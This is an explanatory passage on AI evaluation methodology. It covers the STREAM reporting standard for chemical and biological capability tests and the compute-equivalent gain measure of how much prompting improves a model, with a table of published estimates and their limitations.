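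A reader still needs to know what the testers did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 questions for a report to answer, several of which match the list above. The report should name the exact model version, describe the elicitation in enough detail, state the uncertainty and the number of runs, and give results under alternative conditions. It should also say which safety measures were active, because a refusal can be mistaken for ignorance. If a model graded the answers, the report should say whether anyone compared its grades with human grades.

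McCaslin and colleagues point out that the standard covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could meet the standard by perfectly describing a weak prompt. The description would at least let an outside expert see that the prompt was weak.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The AI Security Institute writes that elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a measure and gives similar figures, though some of its estimates are much higher than twentyfold.

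The measure addresses a real difficulty, which is that 5 points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than 5 points on another. It converts both into the amount of training computation, or compute, that would have produced the same improvement:

1. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score with the better prompt.
2. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model of the same family would need to reach that score with the ordinary prompt.
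3. Divide one by the other.

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A CEG of 1 means that the prompt did not change the score, and a CEG below 1 means that the prompt lowered it. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results, which often give only a lower bound on the CEG.

| Method | Benchmark | Published result | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and exemplars beats the 175-billion version without them | Over 26 |
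| Few-shot | CoQA (questions about a passage) | The 6.7-billion version with exemplars beats the 13-billion version without them | About 2 |
| CoT | GSM8K (arithmetic) | PaLM with 62 billion parameters gains more from CoT than from growing to 540 billion | About 9 |

All versions of GPT-3 trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The version with 175 billion parameters therefore took about 26 times as much compute as the one with 6.7 billion. The prompts need no extra training, but the paper estimates that a chain of thought increases the compute for each answer by up to ten times.

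A CEG is specific to one benchmark, model family and model size. The few-shot figures above differ by a factor of 13, even though the method and model family are the same. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from CoT with models newer than PaLM. They put little confidence in any single estimate and more in the general picture.

The estimates could also be too high. The definition assumes that developers train each model as efficiently as possible, but OpenAI trained the largest GPT-3 on too little text for its size by later standards. A better-trained model might have reached the same score with less compute, which would make $C'$ smaller.

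Comparing a prompting gain to extra training compute can also mislead on knowledge-intensive questions, because more training usually gives a model more stored facts, while a prompt can only help it use the ones it has. If a small model with exemplars gets the same score as a model trained on 26 times the compute, the larger model probably still has more stored facts, and a better prompt might help it use them.

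The measure is hard to apply to GPT-4 because outsiders can't train smaller or larger versions of it. When Davidson and colleagues used GPT-4 in a comparison, they had to rely on an estimate that it took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5.
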